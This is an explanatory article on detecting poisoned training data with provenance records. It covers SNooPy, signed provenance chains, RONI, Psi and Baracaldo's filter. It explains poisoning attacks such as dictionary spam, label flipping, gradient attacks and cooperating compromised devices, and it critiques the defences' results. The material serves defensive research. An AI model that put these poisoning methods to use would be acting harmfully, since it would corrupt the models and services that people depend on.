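Without the notification in step 5, a message in b's log with no acknowledgement could mean either that b never sent it or that a refused to answer. SNooPy can blame b if b didn't report the missing acknowledgement.

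Alice's computer colours each step in the graph yellow while its status is unknown, black if it is legitimate and red if the machine responsible is at fault. To check a step on router b, her computer retrieves b's log and compares it with a hash that b has signed. It then replays the log, running the router's expected program on the logged inputs to see whether this produces the logged messages. Finally, it requests from the other machines any hashes that b signed during the same period. If these are inconsistent with the log, b has been keeping two versions of its log.

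The step turns red if any of these checks fails. If they all succeed, it turns black and Alice can move on to its causes. If b never supplies its log, the step stays yellow. This also counts against b, because an honest machine can always supply its log.

Zhou and colleagues prove two main properties. A step on an honest machine always ends up black, with its true causes and effects, so an attacker can't frame that machine. And if a fault has affected an honest machine, directly or through a chain of messages, Alice will eventually reach a red or yellow step on at least one faulty machine. The proofs assume, among other things, that each machine has a certified key, that nobody can forge an honest machine's signature, and that the software always gives the same output for the same inputs.

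The second property guarantees only that Alice can find one faulty machine. She may be unable to trace past a yellow step, so if the attacker destroys one machine's log, she may have to deal with that machine before she can find the others. Two compromised machines can also exchange messages that never appear in the graph, as long as the messages don't affect an honest machine. SNooPy cannot explain why an entry is missing, and it does nothing until a person notices a problem and queries it.

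### Tests and costs

Zhou and colleagues tried SNooPy on three programs. Quagga exchanges routes between networks using BGP, the internet's routing protocol. Chord finds which of many machines stores an item. Hadoop MapReduce splits a large computation among many machines. They left Quagga unchanged and wrote 626 lines of code for a proxy that monitors its messages, plus four rules describing how routes may depend on each other. Hadoop needed fewer than 100 changed or added lines, and another 550 to connect it to SNooPy.

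In one Hadoop test, 20 rented machines counted the words in a 1.2 GB collection of web text. The output listed 10,000 occurrences of "squirrel." A query on that number showed that one worker process had contributed 9,993 of them, while two others had contributed 3 and 4. A further query on the 9,993 showed that only two were genuine. Zhou and colleagues had tampered with that worker so that it added 9,991 false occurrences, and replaying its task on the original text didn't reproduce them.

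They ran five such queries, each on a healthy system and on one with a planted fault, and SNooPy identified the source every time. Because they tested few cases and chose the faults themselves, the proofs are stronger evidence that SNooPy works against an attacker. The tests are more informative about its overhead.

| | Quagga | Chord | Hadoop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the test | 35 routing programs in 10 networks | 50 or 250 simulated machines | 20 machines |
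| Average message | 68 bytes | 145 bytes | 1.08 MB |
| Network traffic | about 16 times the original | between the other two | 0.2% more |
| Log per machine per minute | 0.74 MB | from 0.066 MB | under 0.1 MB |
| Time to answer a query | under 5 s or 19 s, depending on the query | under 5 s | 68 s |

The traffic increases differ because SNooPy adds a fixed overhead of about 365 bytes to every message, including the acknowledgement. That is several times the size of a Quagga message but negligible for Hadoop. Even with the increase, Quagga's traffic was only 78.2 kilobits per second. Holding messages for up to a tenth of a second and sending them in batches cut the increase from about 16-fold to 4.8-fold.

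A week of logs would take between 665 MB and 7.3 GB per machine, not counting the periodic snapshots that let a replay start partway through. Zhou and colleagues estimated the extra processor load for signatures and hashes at under 4% of one core in all three programs. In Chord, the traffic and log size per machine grew only slowly as the number of machines increased from 10 to 500.

### A signed history that travels with a file

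SNooPy leaves each machine's record on that machine and collects it when somebody asks. This doesn't suit a file that passes between organisations, because the recipient may not have access to the earlier computers. *The Case of the Fake Picasso* (Hasan, Sion and Winslett, 2009) described a provenance chain that travels with the file.

*Secure provenance*, a shorter article by Hasan, Sion and Winslett from the same year, illustrates the problem with a medical record. Dr. Alice refers a patient to Dr. Bob for a test. Bob misdiagnoses her, and Dr. Charlie treats her based on that diagnosis. When the patient sues, Bob wants to change his diagnosis in the record and alter the record's history to match. Restricting access to the file doesn't prevent this, because Bob may own the computer that stores it.

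Each person who changes the file adds an entry to the chain with these fields:

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| U | the user who made the changes |
| W | the changes, which the user can encrypt |
| hash(D) | a hash of the whole file after the changes |
| I | keys that let chosen auditors read the encrypted parts |
| public | optionally, a certificate with the user's public key |
| C | a signed checksum that links the entry to the one before |

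To make the checksum, the user's software hashes the other five fields, attaches the checksum of the previous entry and signs the result with the user's private key. For Bob's entry, the second in the chain, this gives

C₂ = S_Bob( hash(U₂, W₂, hash(D₂), I₂, public₂) | C₁ )

where S_Bob is Bob's signature and the vertical bar means joining two pieces together. Charlie's checksum, C₃, then covers C₂ in the same way.

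An auditor starts with the first entry, gets the signer's public key from a source she trusts, and checks the signature. She repeats this for each entry in the chain, then hashes the file and compares the result with the hash in the last entry. She can do all this without reading the encrypted parts. An auditor who can read everything can also undo the recorded changes one by one, checking each earlier version against its hash until she reaches an empty file.

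If Bob changes only the file, its hash no longer matches the last entry. If he also rewrites his own entry, he can sign it again, but Charlie's checksum still covers the old one and Bob can't produce Charlie's signature. Removing Alice's entry or inserting a new one before Charlie's fails for the same reason. Bob also can't deny having written his entry or attach the chain to a file with different contents.

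A forger could do more if nobody honest had signed after him. The last person in a chain can remove the most recent entries, restore an earlier version of the file and continue from there, provided the person whose entry then comes last cooperates. Hasan and colleagues give the example of a document whose last two entries are a change and a stamp of approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. Two conspirators can remove both entries and write a different change, but they can't put the old stamp back because its signature covers the change they removed.

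The chain also doesn't help if somebody deletes it, or if a spy memorises a document and types it out again. Hasan and colleagues argue that this matters little in many uses, because forgers usually want to make a history look more respectable rather than remove it. A pharmacy won't accept drugs unless their history shows that they came through certain middlemen, so a criminal gains nothing by removing it. This protection depends on the pharmacy refusing drugs without a history, and a company that also accepts training data without one would lack it.

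Hasan and colleagues built the scheme into Sprov, a library that replaces the standard functions programs use to read and write files. They reported that recording all changes to files adds 1% to 13% to running time under typical workloads. *Preventing history forgery with secure provenance* (2009), the journal version of the work, gives an overhead of 12% to 16% when Sprov also records reads. In the earlier paper, Hasan and colleagues had chosen not to track reads, arguing that an adversary can always read a file through some channel that nobody monitors.

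The 1% to 13% range leaves out some of the harder cases. In one realistic workload, from home directories on a university campus, more than 80% of the operations were writes, and the overhead reached almost 36% when Sprov stored the chains on an ordinary disk. It fell to about 6.5% when Sprov kept the chains in memory and copied them to disk periodically. Overhead was also high for very small files, because each signature took 1.5 milliseconds however little the user had written.

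### Protecting the record at the device

For training data, the first entry often comes from a device such as a camera, whose key needs protection so that an attacker can't copy it and sign as that camera from elsewhere. The 2017 method by Baracaldo and colleagues assumes that an existing provenance framework supplies records nobody can forge or later deny. They cite frameworks based on trusted computing hardware, physical unclonable functions and blockchains.

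Trusted computing hardware keeps the key in a protected part of the device, where ordinary software can use it to sign but can't read it. The hardware can often also sign a statement listing the software the device has started. A physical unclonable function uses tiny, accidental differences between chips of the same design. These differences make each chip respond differently to the same electrical input, and the device can use the response to identify itself or to recreate a key without storing it permanently. A blockchain protects records after they leave the device. Many parties hold copies of a ledger in which each block contains a hash of the previous one, so no single party can rewrite an old record unnoticed.

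Baracaldo and colleagues call the frameworks "tamper-free", a stronger term than the evidence in this area supports. SNooPy and the provenance chain are tamper-evident, meaning they expose many changes but do not stop an attacker from making them. Zhou and colleagues avoided relying on trusted hardware partly because attackers have sometimes broken it.

### An authentic record of false data

Even a perfectly protected record can contain data that were false when they entered the system. SNooPy accepts each machine's local inputs without checking them. If router b claims a link to c that does not exist, it can log the claim, sign it and derive routes from it as its program requires. Replaying the log gives the same routes, so every step appears black. Alice may recognise the lie if she knows where the cables run, but SNooPy can't detect it automatically, because the other machines can't observe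 b's inputs. SNooPy caught the extra squirrels because the worker had added them to its output. If somebody had put the 9,991 extra squirrels into the text before the count began, the worker would have counted them correctly and SNooPy would have found no fault.

The same applies to camera 7 in the security-camera example. An attacker can make it sign pictures of an empty corridor while people are walking through it. If he does this by altering the camera's software, trusted hardware may reveal the change. But he can instead hold a photograph of the empty corridor in front of the lens, which leaves the software intact and the key on the device. The camera and time in the record, camera 7 at 14:07, are then correct. The signed record is authentic, meaning that it came from that camera and nobody has altered it since, but the picture misrepresents the corridor.

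But the attacker can no longer hide where his pictures came from. Without camera 8's key, he can't pass any of them off as camera 8's, so all the false pictures he makes with camera 7 stay in camera 7's segment.

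## The first filter to use provenance against poisoned training data, 2008 to 2017

The camera company needs more than an unforgeable record of origin to work out which camera to suspect. In 2017, Baracaldo and colleagues looked for suspect sources by training one model with each source's data and one without it, then comparing their accuracy. They took this comparison from work on spam filters, where researchers had applied it to one email at a time, without any record of origin.

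### Testing one email at a time

SpamBayes is a spam filter that learns from mail its users have sorted into spam and ham (legitimate mail). It scores each word by how often it appears in each group. It then combines the scores of the words in a new message to label the message ham, spam or unsure. Users have to retrain the filter regularly because both kinds of mail change, which gives an attacker a chance to poison the training data.

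In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked the spam filter SpamBayes with spam emails that each contained a whole dictionary, to make it treat ordinary words as signs of spam. In one version, each email contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups. When these emails made up 1% of the training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate emails.

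As a defence, Nelson and colleagues proposed Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. To test a candidate email, the defender does the following:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing mail as a training sample, and 50 as a validation sample.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count how many more mistakes the second filter makes on the validation sample.
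4. Repeat this with five different draws and average the results.
5. Leave the candidate out of the real training set if it causes many extra mistakes.

They tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven kinds of dictionary email. About 25 of the 50 validation messages were ham. Adding a dictionary email made the filter classify at least 6.8 fewer ham messages correctly on average, while adding an ordinary spam message reduced the number by at most 4.4. Any threshold between these numbers separates the two groups perfectly. Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary, and the perfect separation slightly overstates how well the method works because they could see both groups before choosing the threshold.

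The small training sample matters because a single email would hardly register in a full inbox. Before some smoothing, SpamBayes scores a word w as

score(w) = N_H · S(w) / ( N_H · S(w) + N_S · H(w) )

where N_H and N_S are the numbers of ham and spam messages in the training set, and H(w) and S(w) are the numbers of those that contain the word. A score of 0 means ham and 1 means spam. Suppose a sample has ten messages of each kind, and the word "meeting" appears in two ham messages and no spam. Its score is 0. One dictionary email raises it to 10 / (10 + 22), or about 0.31. In an inbox with 5,000 messages of each kind, where "meeting" appears in 1,000 ham messages, the same email raises the score only to about 0.001.

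RONI failed against what Nelson and colleagues call a focused attack. The attacker wants the filter to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, so he sends spam containing the words he expects in it. The attack affects an email that hasn't arrived yet, so the filter's accuracy on the validation sample barely changes unless that sample happens to contain something similar.

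### Setting the threshold from clean mail

Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), added a way to choose the threshold. He started with an inbox of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, and set aside 50 as a calibration set. He then drew three pairs of samples from the other 950, with 100 messages for training and 100 for testing in each pair.

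To learn how much an ordinary message affects the filter, he measured how adding each calibration message to the training sample changed the numbers of ham and spam messages the filter classified correctly. He rejected a suspect message if its effect on either number was more than three standard deviations below the median for the calibration messages. Every dictionary email's effect was more than five standard deviations from the median, so RONI caught them all. In the table, dictionary emails make up 1% of the training messages.

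| Training mail | Ham correct without RONI | Ham correct with RONI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 97% | 95% |
| Emails with an English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Emails with common Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Emails with every possible word (simulated) | 4.6% | 95% |

With no attack (first row), RONI still rejected 2.8% of the ham and 3.1% of the ordinary spam. The filter then recognised slightly less ham, although its accuracy on spam rose from 80% to 87%. Nelson also warned that RONI may slow learning, because a new type of spam can resemble ham at first and fail the test.

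Calibration helped little against focused attacks. RONI removed 7% of the attack emails when the attacker guessed a tenth of the words in the target message, and 25% when he guessed all of them. Even in the latter case, the filter delivered only 21% of the target messages as legitimate mail.

### Why one example is hard to judge

Dictionary emails are unusually easy to catch because each contains tens of thousands of words, whereas a poisoned camera picture is no bigger than a clean one. If an attacker has added 100 similar pictures to a training set of 1,000, removing one leaves the other 99 in place, and retraining produces nearly the same classifier.

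Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it changes only when the classifier's answer changes for at least one trusted picture. With 300 trusted pictures, the smallest possible change is a third of a percentage point, and many single examples will produce no change at all. IBM's description of its project, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, gives this as a reason poisoned data may escape RONI. Training on small samples increases the effect of each poisoned example, but it does the same for harmless ones, which is why ordinary spam could reduce the number of correct answers from Nelson's filter by as much as 4.4.

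Chakarov, Nori and colleagues (2016) met the same difficulty in *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* while looking for accidental errors. They describe a developer who trains a classifier to tell vehicles from animals. A faulty script has labelled all five cars in her training set as animals, so the classifier calls a new car an animal. Tracing the error back doesn't help, because the model depends on every training example. She flips one label at a time and retrains, but nothing changes. Flipping the labels of several cars together does help, but there are far too many possible sets of examples to try.

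Chakarov and colleagues compare this to an election that A wins by 56 votes to 45. Everyone who voted for A contributed, yet no single voter could have changed the outcome. One can still give each voter a share of the responsibility by considering other ways the rest might have voted. Applied to training data, this gives a score called the Probability of Sufficiency:

PS(i) = Pr( error if example i has its actual label | no error, and example i has the opposite label )

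The calculation starts with many hypothetical versions of the training set in which some labels differ from the real ones. It keeps only those in which example i has the opposite label and the model makes no error on the test example. The score is the share of these versions, weighted by probability, in which restoring example i's actual label brings the error back.

In an election where all three voters chose A, no single vote decided the result, because A would still have won 2 to 1 if any one voter had switched to B. The first voter's score is based on the cases in which she votes B and B wins, which are B-B-B, B-B-A and B-A-B. Switching her vote to A makes A win in the last two, so her score is 2/3 if all three cases are equally likely.

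A training set of 1,000 examples with two possible labels can be labeled in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, and the developer would have to train a new model for each. To reduce this work, Chakarov and colleagues built a tool, Psi, that samples only labelings that differ from the real one in a few places, uses each sample to score many examples, and estimates the retrained model from values saved during one full training run. The estimate requires a separate approximation for each training algorithm, and they worked it out for two, logistic regression and boosted decision trees. Runs on sets of 1,000 to 4,000 examples took 12 to 58 minutes.

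In one test, they took 2,000 film reviews, chose a word that appeared in 10% of them, and labelled all of those reviews as negative. Of the examples that Psi flagged, 58% were really mislabelled under logistic regression and 100% under decision trees, compared with 10% if picked at random. On artificial data with errors scattered at random, this share ranged from 11% to 93%. Psi did poorly where the random errors had barely changed the classifier, because there was little damage to trace.

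### Testing a whole source at once

RONI and Psi score examples individually. Baracaldo and colleagues instead remove all the data from one source together to see its combined effect. They believed their defence was the first to use provenance to filter training data, since earlier provenance systems had mainly helped investigators after the damage was done.

The method depends on the attacker controlling only some of the sources, since breaking into every camera may take more resources than he has. In the threat model, he can change both the pictures and the labels from the cameras he controls, and he can study data similar to the company's to work out which changes will do the most harm. He aims to lower overall accuracy, and he can't alter the provenance records.

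The company needs a trusted set and has to choose a provenance feature, such as the camera or the annotator, that matches the way the poison is likely to cluster. Algorithm 1 then runs as follows:

1. Set the trusted pictures aside for testing, and group the rest into segments by the chosen feature.
2. Pick a segment. Train one model on all the untrusted pictures and another on the same pictures without that segment.
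3. Test both models on the trusted set.
4. If the model trained without the segment is more accurate, flag the segment as suspicious and remove it from the training data.
5. Go on to the next segment, using whatever training data remain.

Suppose the company has ten cameras with 100 pictures each and 300 trusted pictures, and an attacker controls camera 7. Part of a run might look like this, with invented numbers:

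| Segment under test | Trusted pictures correct with the segment | Correct without it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera 1 | 240 | 237 | keep |
| Camera 2 | 240 | 240 | keep |
| Camera 7 | 240 | 264 | remove |
| Camera 8 | 264 | 265 | remove |

Removing camera 7 raises accuracy from 80% to 88%. The models for camera 8 start from this improved training set, so the order of testing can affect the results.

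The company loses Camera 8's 100 pictures, none of them poisoned, because the model trained without them happened to get one more trusted picture right. Algorithm 1 has no threshold, so it removes a segment for any improvement, however small. Baracaldo and colleagues added a calibrated threshold in later versions. Even when a segment does contain poison, removing it also discards any clean data in it.

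Choosing the wrong feature weakens the test. If annotator 12 has taken a bribe and mislabelled 100 pictures, ten from each camera, then leaving out one camera's pictures removes only a tenth of the bad labels. Accuracy may not rise, because the company also loses 90 good examples. If the company segments by annotator instead, leaving out annotator 12's pictures removes all 100 bad labels.

Like RONI, the filter is weak against focused attacks because it relies on changes in accuracy on a trusted set. It can also miss a backdoor if no trusted picture contains the trigger.

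### What the comparison costs

RONI trains at least one new model for every example it tests. For 1,000 pictures from ten cameras, it trains at least 1,000 models, while the provenance filter trains about 11. One of those is trained on all 1,000 pictures, and each of the other ten leaves out the pictures from one camera.

As printed, Algorithm 1 trains two models for every segment, or 20 in total, but nine of these are repeats. If the company keeps a segment, it can reuse the model trained on all the data for the next comparison, and if it removes the segment, it can reuse the model it just trained without it.

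Comparing the number of trainings exaggerates the saving, however, because RONI trains on small samples. The table adds up the examples used to train each model for these 1,000 pictures, leaving out the few extra trainings that calibration needs.

| Method | Models trained | Examples in each | Total examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RONI with the 2008 settings | 5,005 | 20 or 21 | about 105,000 |
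| RONI with the 2010 settings | 3,003 | 100 or 101 | about 303,000 |
| Provenance filter | 11 | 1,000 or 900 | 10,000 |

If training time is proportional to the number of examples, RONI takes about 10 to 30 times as long as the filter, rather than the 90 times or more implied by the ratio of 1,000 to 11. If training time grows with the square of the number of examples, RONI with the 2008 settings would take only about a quarter as long as the filter.

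The reduction in computation also depends on having few sources. Credit card accounts are one of the paper's examples of a provenance feature, and a card company has many of them. If the 1,000 examples were transactions from 500 accounts, the filter would need 501 models with nearly 1,000 examples each, which would take more computation than RONI with either setting in the table. Each segment would hold only two transactions, so its effect would be almost as hard to see as that of a single example.

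### When none of the data can be trusted

A company without a trusted set has to test its models on data that may also contain poison. Algorithm 2 uses provenance a second time to deal with this:

1. Group the data into segments by the chosen provenance feature.
2. Assign half of each segment at random to a training set and the other half to an evaluation set.
3. For each segment, train one model on the whole training set and another without that segment.
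4. Take the same segment's data out of the evaluation set, and test both models on what is left.
5. If the model trained without the segment is more accurate, permanently remove the segment from both sets.

Step 4 prevents a source from influencing its own evaluation. Half of camera 7's false pictures are in the evaluation set, where their false labels count as correct. A model trained on camera 7's pictures will tend to agree with those labels, so removing camera 7 from training can appear to reduce accuracy.

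Baracaldo and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation in which each data point is a single number x with a label of 0 or 1. They drew 200 legitimate values of x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10. Each legitimate point received the label 1 with probability

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The best rule is therefore to predict 1 when x is above 0 and 0 when it is below. They then added poisoned points from one source, 10 at x = 10 and 20 at x = 1, all labeled 0. A legitimate point would almost certainly be labeled 1 at x = 10, and would be labeled 1 73% of the time at x = 1. They put half of all the points in the training set and half in the evaluation set.

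Logistic regression, the classifier in this example, learns a boundary between the two answers. With the poison in the training set, it put the boundary at 2.84 instead of near 0. Without the poison, the boundary was at −0.20. The second model is clearly better, but whether the test shows this depends on the evaluation set:

| Evaluation set | Accuracy with the source in training | Accuracy without it | Result |
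| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Includes the source's points | 82% | 78% | poison stays |
| Leaves out the source's points | 82% | 93% | poison goes |

The difference comes from the poisoned points at x = 1, which lie between the two boundaries. The poisoned model classifies them as 0, which matches their false label. The better model classifies them as 1, and the test counts this as a mistake. The points at x = 10 are above both boundaries, so both models get them "wrong" and they don't affect the difference.

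The original RONI could not make this correction. Without provenance, a defender can still split the data in two, but can't tell which evaluation examples came from the same source as the suspect training examples, so doesn't know which to remove.

Baracaldo and colleagues give the total number of points in the simulation as 240, but 200, 10 and 20 add up to 230. The misprint may be in the number of points at x = 1. If there were 20, split evenly, the accuracies in the second row of the table imply that the first row should be about 80% and 81%, so the filter would have barely caught the source. If there were 30, the total would be 240 and the first row would be about 81% and 78%, much closer to the published figures. An uneven random split could also explain the difference. In either case, the reason for removing the suspect's points is the same.

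A second error, in line 15 of Algorithm 2, would affect anyone who implemented the algorithm as printed. The line is supposed to update the evaluation set after the filter flags a source, but it removes the data from all the other sources and keeps only the flagged source's points. Every later source would then be tested only on data that the filter had just judged to be poisoned. The paper's written procedure correctly removes the flagged source from both sets.

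The inventors' patent application, *Detecting And Mitigating Poison Attacks Using Data Provenance* (Baracaldo-Angel, Chen and colleagues, 2020), filed in July 2018, supports the written version. Its method removes the poisoned points from both the training and evaluation sets, then joins the two sets to train the final model, so the unpoisoned data in the evaluation set still contribute to the finished classifier.

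Algorithm 2 removes only the suspect's own data from the evaluation set. If the attacker also controls camera 3, its pictures stay in that set while the company tests camera 7, and he can design them to make camera 7 look honest. The 2017 method assumes that sources act independently, so it doesn't account for this kind of cooperation. A year later, in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues showed that two compromised devices could defeat the test this way.

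## What the filter achieved in tests, and later versions, 2017 to 2023

Baracaldo and colleagues tested their filter on simulated sensors. They generated legitimate and poisoned data points and divided them equally among the sensors. Compromised sensors supplied only poisoned points, and the rest supplied only legitimate ones.

The classifier in every test was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Those nearest examples fix the boundary, so a few poisoned points in the right place can move it. Baracaldo and colleagues trained four SVMs and measured their accuracy on 5,000 legitimate points that they had kept separate:

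- "Perfect detection" learned only from the legitimate points.
- "No defence" learned from everything.
- The provenance filter's SVM learned from whatever Algorithm 1 had left in.
- The baseline's SVM learned from whatever calibrated RONI had left in.

### How much trusted data the filter needed

The first attack, which Yan Zhou, Murat Kantarcioglu and colleagues published in 2012, uses artificial data with two features and two classes. The attacker takes a legitimate point, flips its label and moves it closer to the other class. Baracaldo and colleagues chose classes that lie close together because this makes the poison hardest to detect. Without a defence, the attack lowered accuracy by about 20%.

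The second attack comes from Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson (who also worked on RONI) and Pavel Laskov. The attacker uses gradient ascent, calculating which small change to a training image would harm the classifier most, making that change and repeating. The images were handwritten digits, and the SVM had to tell 4 from 0.

| | Label-flipping attack | Gradient attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest / compromised devices | 10 / 2 | 10 / 2 |
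| Points per device | 100 | 10 |
| Runs averaged | 20 | 5 |
| Trusted points for the filter to beat no defence | 120 | 90, the smallest number tried |
| Trusted points for the filter to come close to perfect detection | 280 | 150 |
| Trusted points for RONI to beat no defence | poor results at every size | 120 |

RONI may have been at a disadvantage. Both methods received trusted sets of the same size, but RONI had to divide its set into three parts, while the filter could use its whole set for testing. RONI's stated settings also add up to 170 points (50, 100 and 20), but the tests started with trusted sets of 40 and 90 points, and Baracaldo and colleagues do not explain how they adapted the settings.

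A more serious problem is that the trusted sets were large compared with the data they protected. In the gradient attack, the filter needed 150 trusted images to perform best, but the honest devices had supplied only 100. A company with 150 checked images could train on those and ignore the rest. None of the four SVMs was trained on the trusted data alone, so the tests don't show whether adding the filtered data would have improved the results.

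### Results by share of compromised devices

Baracaldo and colleagues next varied the number of compromised devices and the number of points each device supplied, using the label-flipping attack. These are the main rows of their results, as percentages of test points classified correctly:

| Points per device | Devices compromised | Perfect detection | No defence | Provenance filter | Calibrated RONI |
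| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 87.32 | 68.44 | 80.18 | 73.47 |
| 10 | 20% | 90.47 | 50.14 | 75.36 | 50.58 |
| 10 | 30% | 88.84 | 50.00 | 66.47 | 50.00 |
| 10 | 50% | 84.61 | 50.00 | 67.01 | 50.00 |
| 10 | 70% | 76.90 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| 50 | 10% | 93.06 | 85.79 | 83.43 | 89.04 |
| 50 | 20% | 92.98 | 62.09 | 72.84 | 65.91 |
| 50 | 30% | 92.64 | 50.15 | 73.02 | 50.62 |
| 50 | 50% | 92.47 | 50.00 | 83.25 | 50.00 |
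| 50 | 70% | 91.36 | 50.00 | 56.29 | 50.00 |
| 70 | 10% | 92.87 | 87.82 | 87.99 | 90.09 |
| 70 | 20% | 92.97 | 67.56 | 79.18 | 72.76 |
| 70 | 30% | 92.97 | 51.01 | 72.84 | 52.17 |
| 70 | 50% | 92.63 | 50.00 | 71.97 | 50.00 |
| 70 | 70% | 92.56 | 50.00 | 59.77 | 50.00 |

Once 30% of the devices were compromised, the undefended SVM and RONI were both close to 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing between two equally common classes. The filter still reached 66% to 73%, but it fell well short of perfect detection. With 50 points per device and 20% of devices compromised, it recovered about a third of the accuracy lost to the attack.

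The filter did worst when the attack was weakest. With 50 points per device and 10% of devices compromised, it scored 83.43%, below both the undefended SVM (85.79%) and RONI (89.04%). With 70 points per device, it scored about the same as the undefended SVM, and RONI again did better.

The perfect-detection column also suggests how well training on the trusted data alone would have worked. If the test used ten devices, as the team's 2018 version did, with 70 points per device and 60% compromised, then 280 points were legitimate. An SVM trained on just those scored 92.45%, higher than the filter in any row. If the 280 trusted points in the earlier test resembled the legitimate data, training on them directly would probably have worked about as well as filtering. The filter is more useful when the trusted data are too narrow to train on, for example if they all come from cameras in one locked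 room, but the simulations didn't include that case.

Some of the paper's text is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Baracaldo and colleagues write that, in runs with 100 points per device, neither method improved accuracy once half or more of the devices were compromised. The table doesn't cover those runs, but with 50% of devices compromised, it lists the filter's accuracy as 67%, 83% and 72% for 10, 50 and 70 points per device, compared with 50% without a defense. It is unclear why going from 70 points to 100 would eliminate a gain of 22 percentage points. The 83% figure is also odd, because the filter scored only about 73% with fewer devices compromised. It could be chance or a misprint.

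They also conclude that the filter's lead over RONI tends to shrink as each device supplies more data points, but this is true only when 10% or 20% of devices are compromised. Averaged over all seven shares of compromised devices they tried, the lead was 12.8 percentage points with 10 data points per device, 15.7 with 50 and 14.5 with 70.

### Why the filter removes honest devices

The SVM trained after filtering averaged 83.43%, so the filter must have discarded honest devices in at least some runs. If it had removed nothing, the SVM would have matched the undefended one at 85.79%, and if it had removed only the compromised device, the SVM would have matched perfect detection at 93.06%.

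A likely cause is that Algorithm 1 has no margin. With a trusted set of 120 points, one extra correct answer raises accuracy by 0.83 percentage points, which is enough for the algorithm to flag an honest device.

This can easily happen by chance. Suppose that leaving out an honest device changes the SVM's answer on two trusted points, and that each change is equally likely to be for better or worse. There is a one in four chance that both are improvements. If nine honest devices each face that risk independently, the filter will discard about two of them on average and has less than an 8% chance of keeping all nine.

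Each false alarm removes good training data and can also strengthen the effect of any poison that remains. If nine honest devices and one compromised device each contribute 50 data points, the poison is 10% of the training set. If the filter then discards the data from two honest devices and misses the compromised one, the share rises to 12.5%.

The filter can also miss poison when many devices are compromised. If four devices out of ten supply the same kind of poison, removing one device's data leaves the poison from the other three. The SVM may then do no better than guessing whether or not that device's data is included, so the filter detects no improvement and keeps the data.

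Baracaldo and colleagues suggested a variant that might avoid this. The company would split its trusted data in two, train a model on one half, and use the other half to test whether adding a device's data makes the model worse. Every comparison would then start from a clean model. They thought this would work better when much of the untrusted data is poisoned and there is enough trusted data, but left it for future work.

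### Adding a margin

In their 2018 paper on the Internet of Things, meaning networks of connected sensors and other devices, Baracaldo and colleagues added a calibration step to measure how much an honest device affects accuracy by chance:

1. Remove one device's data at random from the untrusted set, and draw the same amount of data at random from the trusted set.
2. Train one classifier with the trusted sample added and another without it.
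3. Record the difference in accuracy on the remaining trusted points.

They repeated this 20 times. The filter then removed a device only if leaving it out improved accuracy by more than the mean of the recorded changes plus one standard deviation.

This threshold is still low. If the changes follow a normal distribution, about 16% of honest devices will exceed it. With nine honest devices, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly 80%. Nelson's calibrated RONI required three standard deviations, which about one honest example in 740 would exceed under the same assumption. Baracaldo and colleagues note that users can raise the threshold, but that the filter then misses more poison.

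Calibration also uses up trusted data. With 300 trusted points and 100 points per device, each trial leaves only 200 points for the test. In the label-flipping attack, the calibrated filter began to do better than having no defence at 100 trusted points instead of 120, but it needed 380 instead of 280 for near-perfect detection.

With ten devices, 100 points per device and 300 trusted points, the later version of the filter improved accuracy even when seven devices were compromised. The 2017 paper, also using 100 points per device, had reported no improvement when more than half the devices were compromised. The margin may explain the difference, but the papers don't isolate its effect from other changes.

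The 2018 paper also deals with cases, such as credit card accounts, where there are too many sources for any single one to make a visible difference. The defender picks 10 to 20 sources at random, trains one model on them and another on the same sources plus the suspect source, then repeats this with other random picks and averages the results. This resembles RONI's use of small training samples, but with whole sources instead of single emails.

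Baracaldo and colleagues expected RONI to take about m times as long as the filter, where m is the average number of points per device. They confirmed that the filter was faster, but by much less than this. In their patent application, Baracaldo-Angel and colleagues report that RONI took two to three times as long. The difference was probably smaller than expected because RONI used small training samples.

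### When two devices cooperate

In 2018, Baracaldo and colleagues worked through an example of two devices cooperating to defeat Algorithm 2, the version without trusted data.

It again has 200 legitimate points along a line, with the true boundary between labels 0 and 1 at x = 0. Device A adds 40 points at x = 5 and device B adds 40 at x = 2.5, all falsely labelled 0. Training on all 280 points moves the boundary to x = 4.54.

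When the filter tests device A, it takes A's points out of the evaluation set but leaves B's in. The model trained with A's data classifies B's points as 0, which agrees with their false labels. Without A, the boundary moves back towards zero and the model classifies B's points as 1. This is the right answer for most real data at x = 2.5, but the test counts it as wrong. Measured accuracy falls from 89% to 78%, so A's data appears to help and the filter keeps it.

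Device B can also make an honest device look malicious by adding points, again falsely labelled 0, just beyond the poisoned boundary. The model trained on all the data classifies these points as 1, which the test counts as mistakes. When the filter trains a model without an honest device's data, the poison has more influence and pushes the boundary past B's points. This model classifies them as 0, matching their false labels, so its measured accuracy is higher and the filter removes the honest device.

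As a defence, Baracaldo and colleagues propose retesting devices. B's points lie near the shifted boundary and look like ordinary poison, so the filter should eventually catch B. It can then retest both the devices it kept and those it removed, without B's interference. The filter does catch B in their example, but the roles there are fixed, with B covering for A. An attacker could give both devices both kinds of points so that each covers for the other, which might be harder for the filter to detect.

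Another drawback of repeated testing is that the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of devices. Ten devices might need up to 100 tests, and 500 credit card accounts up to 250,000. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest starting with the devices whose points lie closest to the shifted boundary, because the cooperating devices are probably among them.

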